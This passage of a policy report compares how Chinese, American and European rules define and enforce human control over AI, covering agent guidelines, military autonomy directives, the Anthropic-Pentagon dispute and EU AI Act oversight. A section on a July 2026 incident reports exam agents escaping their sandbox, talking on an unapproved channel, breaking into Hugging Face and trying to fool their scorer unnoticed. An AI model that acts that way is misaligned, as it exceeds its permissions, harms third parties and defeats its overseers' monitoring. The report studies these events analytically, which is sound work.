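The labelling standards are weaker evidence than they appear, because labels on synthetic images and text are part of content control, which was already the regulator's priority. The standards show that TC260 can move quickly on a subject that matters to its superiors, but it is not yet clear whether circuit breakers matter to them.

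### The Cybersecurity Law and the 2026 rules

Human control came closest to national legislation in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. Caixin (2025) noted that China has no unified AI law and that Article 20 was the Cybersecurity Law's first article on AI. In the translation by the law firm Haynes Boone, Article 20 says the state "improves AI ethical norms, strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision". The state also supports research on algorithms and the construction of computing power. The article assigns all of these tasks to the state and places no duties on developers.

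The same amendment raised the law's fines. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), an operator of critical infrastructure now faces up to 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million) and other network operators up to 2 million yuan. These fines apply to failures of cybersecurity protection under Article 61. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* says the amendments did not change operators' obligations.

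Officials acknowledged that China needed more law on AI. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Vice-Minister of Justice Li Mingzheng said China would "precisely set legal red lines and high lines" for AI, according to China Daily. Under the 2017 plan, China was to have an initial set of AI laws and regulations by 2025.

The most detailed text of 2026 covers AI agents. The Cyberspace Administration, the state planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued it on 8 May, according to Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026). The guidelines, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make by itself. Even when an agent decides by itself, users must keep "the right to know and the ultimate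 decision-making authority", and the agent must not exceed what they authorised.

A person has a meaningful final say over an irreversible act only if the agent asks first. An agent can often cancel a train ticket it booked by mistake, but it cannot unsend a confidential email. The document leaves it to later rules to sort particular acts into the three groups.

The agencies want routine early-warning systems for spotting risks and intervening, with people and software jointly reviewing and blocking an agent's actions. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and can use registration, testing and product recalls. Office and entertainment agents are subject to self-assessment and industry self-regulation. The document contains no fines or start date. It lists 19 fields in which the agencies want more agents. The official who presented it cited a government target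 of over 70% adoption for agents and similar applications by 2027, but the industry has no numerical target for control.

The ministries have also turned to ethics review. *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026), a blog post, reproduces trial measures that the industry ministry and other departments released on 2 April, with a machine translation. The draft in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) cites the national law on scientific and technological progress as part of its basis. Zhao, a partner at Rimon Law, sees the year's rules on ethics, agents and human-like AI as a shift from broad principles to operational, risk-based regulation.

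Emergency response is the least developed part of the programme. Xi's July speech repeated a call for technological monitoring, risk warning and emergency response that he had made at an earlier Politburo study session, as quoted by the official who presented the agent guidelines. The guidelines cover monitoring and risk warning in some detail, but do not specify whom a developer should notify when an agent escapes human control, or how soon.

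| Document | Whom it addresses | Is it binding? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development plan, 2017 | Ministries and local governments | Yes, as cabinet policy | None for developers |
| Governance principles, 2019 | Everyone involved in developing AI | No | None |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI | No | None |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | All countries, and R&D entities | No | None |
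| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Developers, users and sector regulators | No | None |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, 2026 | The state | Yes | None; the fines belong to other articles |
| Guidelines on agents, 2026 | Government departments and the agent industry | On departments, as policy | No fines; recalls possible in sensitive sectors |

### What "loss of control" means to China's leaders

Chinese writers have no settled definition of 失控 (shikong), "loss of control", as applied to AI, according to the Tsinghua glossary, which proposes one. It defines a system as out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Because either condition is enough, the definition is very broad. It covers a chatbot that gives the wrong train times, as well as a system that does its job perfectly but that nobody can interrupt.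 Framework 2.0 also uses 失控 for weapons knowledge reaching terrorists, even though the model may then be doing exactly what its user asked.

In DigiChina's forum on the July speech, Rebecca Arcesati thought the word most probably meant systems that go wrong. Xi had raised the danger in January 2026 when discussing future technologies in general, but she knew of no earlier time he had applied it to AI specifically. She saw no clear sign that China's leaders worry about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it, roughly the problem of making a model's goals match its makers' intentions.

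The May guidelines support her reading. The official who presented them listed "loss of behavioral control" alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised operations, as another product fault. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider the more dramatic loss-of-control scenarios overstated, because they assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. The experts argue that in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can shut it down.

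Framework 2.0, which lists AI competing against humanity as a risk, is the best evidence on the other side. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations. But technical experts and policy advisers drafted it, and this risk is one of nearly thirty it lists. The framework shows that concern about this risk is respectable in Beijing, but it is much weaker evidence of how far Xi shares that concern.

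Two days before the speech, *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, published an essay that gave human control a wider meaning. Writing under a pen name, Wen Ping argued for keeping technology a tool of humans. Wen worries that people will "abandon independent judgment and submit to the algorithm's output", and that AI will come to decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor question it. The essay draws on Marx, who held that machines extend human powers and should not dominate people, and on Confucius's saying that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning a utensil with one use.

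Arcesati thought that the essay, taken at face value, points to a definition of human control that includes human judgment and power. On this view, people can lose control of a system that works exactly as designed. For example, a loan officer who accepts every score the software produces no longer uses their authority to overrule it, and an off switch would not help. Wen Ping therefore asks for laws, ethics reviews, corporate accountability and better public education.

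The essay leaves open whose judgment needs protecting. Two months earlier the three agencies had recommended agents for administrative approvals, court work and "public opinion guidance", all of which affect what citizens learn and receive. Officials could answer that a human official keeps the final decision. That would preserve the kind of human control that matters to a ministry, but it wouldn't help a citizen who is refused without explanation. Sheehan and Singer write that the party fears AI escaping human, "and therefore the party's", control, and a party official may see little difference between the two.

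Other specialists explain the change through China's foreign policy. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argued in the forum that Chinese officials treated the safety of underlying models as a distant matter while China's models lagged. Now that those models are close to the frontier, she said, a government that wants to lead has to address concerns that other countries share. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. Johanna Costigan, also in the forum, thought the conference's message was aimed at countries without frontier laboratories of their own, not at American policymakers.

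China's answer to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, fits this account. It is a network of existing institutions that launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test models itself. They judged that some of its leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backed it mostly to take part in global discussions.

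Framework 2.0 fits it less well. The framework has an official English translation but was released during China's own Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. Partly for that reason, Sheehan and Singer conclude that it is mainly for domestic readers. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) also found a real change of tone in a speech to Chinese scientists on 8 July, from AI that "might go wrong" to AI that "is going wrong".

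Xi's worry could be sincere and also serve diplomacy, and outsiders cannot know what he thinks. A better test is whether officials accept trade-offs at home to keep AI under human control. They have accepted them to control content, by requiring approval for chatbots, but so far they have required little to prevent loss of control that would slow developers down. One would expect this if leaders saw the danger as real but not yet urgent, which is also how Lu describes their earlier attitude.

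### What Chinese laboratories test and publish

Some Chinese institutions do test AI models for severe risks. Singer and colleagues name three members of the safety network that evaluate models: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They test for a range of problems, from whether a model gives answers that might harm China's image to whether it could help someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of the work was sometimes unclear, and by June 2025 the network's activity abroad had not led to rigorous safety evaluations of China's frontier models.

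The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, acknowledged in January 2026 that defences for AI systems were still exploratory, that testing was getting harder and that traditional management methods were unsuitable. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind America's. In July 2026, Lu still described the requirements on underlying models as modest.

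Disclosure is also limited. The public list of approved chatbots contains no information about how a model behaves when it can run programs or spend money. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what developers may release.

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which makes human control even harder. Framework 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, including defects that pass from a base model into everything built on it. It proposes stronger assessment of such defects, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. One-click control does not work on copies on other people's computers, so the decision to publish may be the last effective human decision about those copies.

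### The Hugging Face break-in and the four rights

An American incident in July 2026 offers a test of what these documents mean by control. Agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity exam escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarised the investigations by OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose was to learn how the exam's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

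The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers in charge, and the company did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

The right to decide failed because people at OpenAI chose the exam, the models and the computing allowance, but no one chose Hugging Face as a target. Their choices still mattered, as OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time and computing to spend on it. The models also lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products.

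Hugging Face had no chance to use the right to refuse in the 2021 norms. That right was meant for customers who are offered an AI service, and Hugging Face was not a customer of these agents. If the right also covers third parties, it failed to protect Hugging Face as soon as the agents got in. If it covers only customers, the people most exposed to a runaway agent have no right under the norms to refuse it.

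Hugging Face's own staff and tools preserved the right to withdraw. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion itself, largely with the help of AI. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* says Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to on 20 July. But the norms promise withdrawal "at any time", and the agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials before the company contained the attack. A smaller company might not have noticed the agents.

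The right to terminate existed but did not work. The agents ran in OpenAI's own research environment, so its staff could in principle have ended the test at any moment. Fortune (2026) reports that staff found the agents' messages in early July and cut off the channel, but that the agents soon began communicating again. During the attack itself, nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. The right to terminate therefore depends on monitoring, which is not among the four rights of 2021. The later documents are better on this point, since the 2023 Initiative calls for AI that people can monitor and the 2026 guidelines call for early warning.

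The incident met both parts of the Tsinghua definition of loss of control, because the agents pursued an aim nobody had given them and their operators failed to intervene effectively. The loss of control was temporary, and it matched only part of the scenario in Framework 2.0. The agents gained access to outside resources on their own, but the investigators traced the attack to an exam score, not to a bid for power over people. Arcesati's reading of 失控 as systems going wrong fits best, if "going wrong" can include hundreds of agents attacking another company.

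It also bears on the views of the Chinese experts who trust in quotas, permissions and shutdown. They are right that humans chose the agents' resources, since OpenAI gave some of them far more computing power than its customers can get. A tighter quota might have ended the attempt early. The case for relying on permissions and shutdown is weaker, because the agents exceeded their permissions and the people who could have shut them down did not know they needed to.

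Assigning responsibility is also difficult. Li Qiang, the law scholar who wrote the Tsinghua glossary, suggests borrowing two tests that courts use in international law to decide whether a state controlled an armed group. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the specific act, and OpenAI gave none. "Overall control" requires a state to train and equip the group and to organise, coordinate or plan its operations. OpenAI trained and equipped its agents, but they coordinated the attack among themselves. If courts used these tests to assign blame, a developer could escape liability because it had lost control. The 2021 norms avoid this result by making humans responsible in every case, but they provide no way to enforce it.

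A Chinese laboratory running the same exam would have fallen outside the chatbot rules. The May 2026 guidelines cover research and development, and the laboratory's agents would plainly have exceeded their authorisation, but the guidelines set no fine for that. Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law might apply to the laboratory if it had neglected its own network security, and might equally apply to the platform that the agents broke into. A foreign laboratory whose agents attacked a Chinese platform would fall under Article 77, which since January 2026 has made any overseas party legally responsible for endangering China's cybersecurity. Where the consequences are grave, the authorities can impose sanctions such as freezing the party's assets.

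## Human control over military AI

Governments rarely dispute in public that people should control weapons that use AI, but they disagree about what a person has to do to be in control. At least three standards are in use, and a hypothetical example illustrates how they differ. A commander sends a drone to search a ten-by-ten-kilometre area of countryside for two hours and destroy enemy artillery. Its software selects and attacks each gun without human approval. An operator watches the video and can recall the drone.

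### Three standards for one drone

The strictest standard, often called a "human in the loop", requires a person to approve every use of force. The drone does not meet it because nobody approves the individual attacks. If a person chose each target, the software could still search for guns, rank them and guide the missile. Taken literally, the standard would also ban the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles, since no sailor can approve each shot in time. But it requires little scrutiny before approval. An operator who has three seconds to look at a box on a screen can formally approve a strike with almost no chance to find a reason to refuse.

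"Meaningful human control" is meant to address that weakness. Article 36, a British disarmament group, brought the phrase into diplomacy in 2013, and states have still not agreed on a definition. Its supporters generally want the people in charge to understand how a weapon will behave, to know enough about the place where they use it, and to limit its targets, its area and how long it operates. The three-second approval would not meet this standard. The drone might meet it over open desert if the commander knew how the software reacts to a tractor or a water tanker, but it probably would not over a town.

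In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement to the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A treaty would have to define these weapons, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) found that international forums had not agreed on a definition.

The standard for the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not specify when the judgment must take place. A commander's decision to launch a drone with a set area, time limit and type of target could therefore meet this requirement.

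The department classifies weapons by who picks the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The category depends on the intended use, so the same drone is semi-autonomous if the commander sends it after the battery behind a certain hill, and autonomous if its orders are to destroy whatever artillery it finds. Just Security warned in July 2026 that people routinely confuse these categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

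Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive them. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it can't, it will stop or ask for more instructions. They also check that trained operators have clear procedures for switching its functions off. The department exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at objects rather than people. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The artillery-hunting drone fits none of the exemptions, but the army could use it with the approvals or a waiver.

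The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face even if the US military had been running them.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. At its release, a Pentagon official acknowledged that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. The directive sets out procedures for catching bad designs. How well they work depends on how thorough the reviewers are, and outsiders have little means of judging that.

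### The American standard under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), criticizes competitors for using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The 90-day deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to American policy.

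Some senators tried to limit what the revision could change. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a rushed update and asked what would reduce the risks if the department shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgment. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force.

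Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a committee text that specifies what "appropriate levels of human judgment" should mean. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to send operators adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic used to select targets. The records may be the most useful requirement, because without them investigators of a mistaken strike can't easily find out whether anyone exercised judgment.

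Meanwhile, the department wants many more such weapons soon. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date it would begin operating. The memo's mission statement for the command, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. A new command needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that if none passes, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Unmanned systems are not always autonomous, since a pilot on the ground can fly a drone. But pilots are expensive to train and enemies can jam their radio links, so a force that wants very many drones has good reason to let software make more of the choices.

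### What China would ban

China's position sounds stricter than America's because China has proposed a ban. In a July 2022 working paper for the UN expert group, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. A weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five basic characteristics listed in the paper. The table applies this test to the artillery drone and two more dangerous versions of it.

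| Characteristic of an unacceptable weapon | Drone that an operator can recall | Drone with no radio link | Drone with no radio link that attacks anyone it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries enough explosive to kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervenes or has control during the whole task | No | Arguably | Arguably |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | No | Yes | Yes |
| It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No | No | Yes |
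| It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No | No |

The drone without a radio link is a realistic weapon because it has no link for an enemy to jam. Nobody could stop it during its two hours of attacks, but the ban would not cover it, because it looks for artillery and its software stays the same. The ban would not cover even the version that attacks anyone it finds, because that version lacks the fifth characteristic, learning things its makers did not expect. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so the ban would add nothing for that drone unless it also began to learn in this way, and a military seems unlikely to order a weapon that did.

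A developer could also comply with the ban easily, by fitting an off switch or freezing the software before launch. Chinese diplomats had taken another permissive position in 2018, when they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them.

The other half of the paper sets stricter requirements by defining acceptable weapons. These may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with the laws of war and always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The drone without a radio link fits neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category, and the paper does not settle what states should do about it. China's position would be demanding if it pressed for a treaty that made the requirements for acceptable weapons binding, but it has offered to prohibit almost nothing.

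### Lima, 2024: nuclear weapons

American and Chinese leaders made their clearest commitment on military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment covers only that decision, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

The statement does not bar either side from using AI in the steps before that decision, such as reading satellite data for signs of an attack, suggesting targets or preparing the options that a leader sees. If such software raised a false alarm and a president had ten minutes to respond, the statement would still be satisfied because a human would make the decision. The leaders also did not announce any way to check compliance.

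The United States appears to have since withdrawn one of its own rules on the subject. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework on AI in national security that barred agencies from removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind that framework "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework itself. The withdrawal is weak evidence of any plan to automate a launch. Congress also included a policy statement in the defence act for 2025 calling for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal it.

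### Shenzhen, 2026: "major military actions"

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he called "SI", for "super intelligence". According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gave three versions of it:

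- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The first version is very broad and might rule out the artillery drone, if each attack counts as a military decision. The other two would not, because one drone destroying a few guns is hardly a major action, and when a general launches a thousand drones at once, a human has been involved in starting the operation. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since someone who passes on a computer's recommendation is involved. If the narrower versions are accurate, the understanding probably permits everything that either country's forces now do.

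The official Chinese account is different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", a phrase he usually uses about AI in general. The report attributes this view to Xi alone and mentions no agreement on weapons or military decisions. Xinhua did report an agreement from the same meeting to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", so it was not leaving out agreements as a general practice.

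Perhaps Trump and Xi discussed weapons, and the Chinese side preferred not to commit its military publicly. Or Xi may have spoken about AI in general, with Trump agreeing and Bessent adding the military detail. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that day that regulation could hamper innovation. Without a common text, it is safer to treat the understanding as an American report of a conversation than as a Chinese commitment. The Lima statement is more reliable because both governments published it.

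No later text seems to have cleared this up. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Even if states agreed on a text, checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for approval looks the same from outside as one that does not, and its owner can change the software overnight. The kind of records the Senate committee wants would let a government check its own forces after a strike, but no army wants to show them to a rival because they would reveal how its weapons find their targets.

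### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the most bitter dispute over control of military AI in 2026 was between the government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. The Defense Department began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025. They then disagreed over how the department could use the model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted access for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

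After talks failed, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security under two laws, one of them a procurement statute that, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, governments had rarely used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military". The Pentagon could instead have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

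Anthropic set the limit on weapons because it considered AI not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous ones, and it opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. It also had reason to distrust the word "lawful", because American law does not ban autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the department can rewrite, as Trump ordered it to do in June. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses is therefore also agreeing to any that the department's future rules allow.

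The government's case was about who commands the military. Trump said the United States would never let the company "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars", the radio station WFMD reported. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on it. There is also a democratic argument for government control, since voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no such power over a software company.

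The courts have split over the designations. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. In the majority opinion, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

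Katsas worries that if Anthropic trained Claude to refuse certain work, Claude might stop halfway through a mission, which no commander could accept. A limit written into a contract is less dangerous, since a breach would normally end in a lawsuit. At a hearing in May, Katsas had also stressed that the model was unpredictable, and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic could have used much the same argument to explain why Claude should not choose whom to kill. Unpredictability is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy a model, but a poor reason to stop a contractor from using it in work unrelated to the military, which was the most far-reaching part of the government's response.

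The Pentagon's complaint closely resembles the one Chinese regulators made about American technology a decade earlier. NSPM-11 goes further than the conditions for suppliers that China gave the WTO in 2016. It requires that no company be able to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. When officials in either country ask for controllable AI, they partly mean that the supplier must not have control over it.

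As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, including when they work as subcontractors. Waivers can last at most a year. CCIA, an American technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

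Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation that the panel upheld still stood. A victory for Anthropic would remove the designation but leave NSPM-11 in force, so the department could still refuse to buy from any company that insists on similar limits.

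## Human oversight and AI safety in European, American and British policy

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, headed "Human oversight", is the most detailed official account of what a human overseer of civilian AI must be able to do. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses loan applications, but not ordinary chatbots. The Act also exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could buy the artillery-hunting drone without meeting any of the Act's requirements.

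### What an overseer must be able to do

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, a software company that sells a credit-scoring system is a provider, and the bank that buys it is a deployer. The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

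Under the second paragraph, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include data governance, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight is therefore a last line of defence, and a provider can't excuse careless data handling by pointing to the person who checks the results.

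The third paragraph requires oversight measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a credit-scoring system might come with a screen showing which facts lowered a score and an instruction that a second employee should review borderline refusals.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

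- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make an override possible, but it does not require the overseer to use it when the system is wrong. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to choose overseers with "competence, training and authority", as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises it. Authority is probably the hardest of the three to provide. A loan officer with an override button may avoid using it if managers ask for a written justification for each override but never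 ask why she agreed with the software.

The last paragraph of Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the strictest. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have each confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these settings could lead to someone being detained.

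### A duty that does not apply yet

Companies originally had to meet these requirements from 2 August 2026. Euronews (2025) reported that the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of a plan to simplify the EU's digital rules. The EU adopted the change on 8 July 2026. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The standards matter because it is hard to design a system that meets the "effectively" requirement without a specified test.

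Stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scorers now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market by their deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, according to the compliance firm Modulos, although those that public authorities use have a separate deadline. A private bank that installs a credit scorer in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 14, and would have a reason to delay a redesign that might improve it.

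Legislators also softened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that employees knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures to help them learn. The separate requirement that high-risk systems have competent overseers remains but, like Article 14, does not apply to any company as of December 2026.

### Whether overseers catch errors

Article 14 rests on the assumption that a trained person who can overrule a system will usually notice when it is wrong. Experiments provide little support for this assumption. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced,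 accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

Those radiologists at least had the image in front of them. A loan officer has much less to check a score against. She may learn years later that an approved customer defaulted, but she never finds out whether a customer she refused would have repaid.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), researchers for the European Commission, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This priority is a different problem from automation bias, and an on-screen warning would not fix it.

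Human oversight may become less effective as AI improves. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an accuracy-trust paradox in which people come to trust an accurate system and so become less likely to notice its failures. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, found that combining the two tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to worsen it when the AI was better. This suggests that an overseer is most useful for a mediocre system, which a bank, for example, has less reason to buy.

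Article 14 can still be useful. To use the stop function, an overseer only has to notice that a system has gone badly wrong, and it is easier to spot a system refusing every applicant from one postcode than one giving a single bad score. But a regulator who wants to know whether oversight works has to measure it. *How to Test for Compliance* contrasts cheap checklists, which may not show whether oversight is effective, with expensive experiments on real overseers. A bank could put known errors in its loan officers' queue and count how many they catch. Article 14 doesn't set a figure for how many errors overseers must catch, whereas China's chatbot standard sets numerical pass marks.

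Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also concluded that having an overseer makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool and blame the employee when it fails. A specialist in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complained that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

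### Loss of control in the European code

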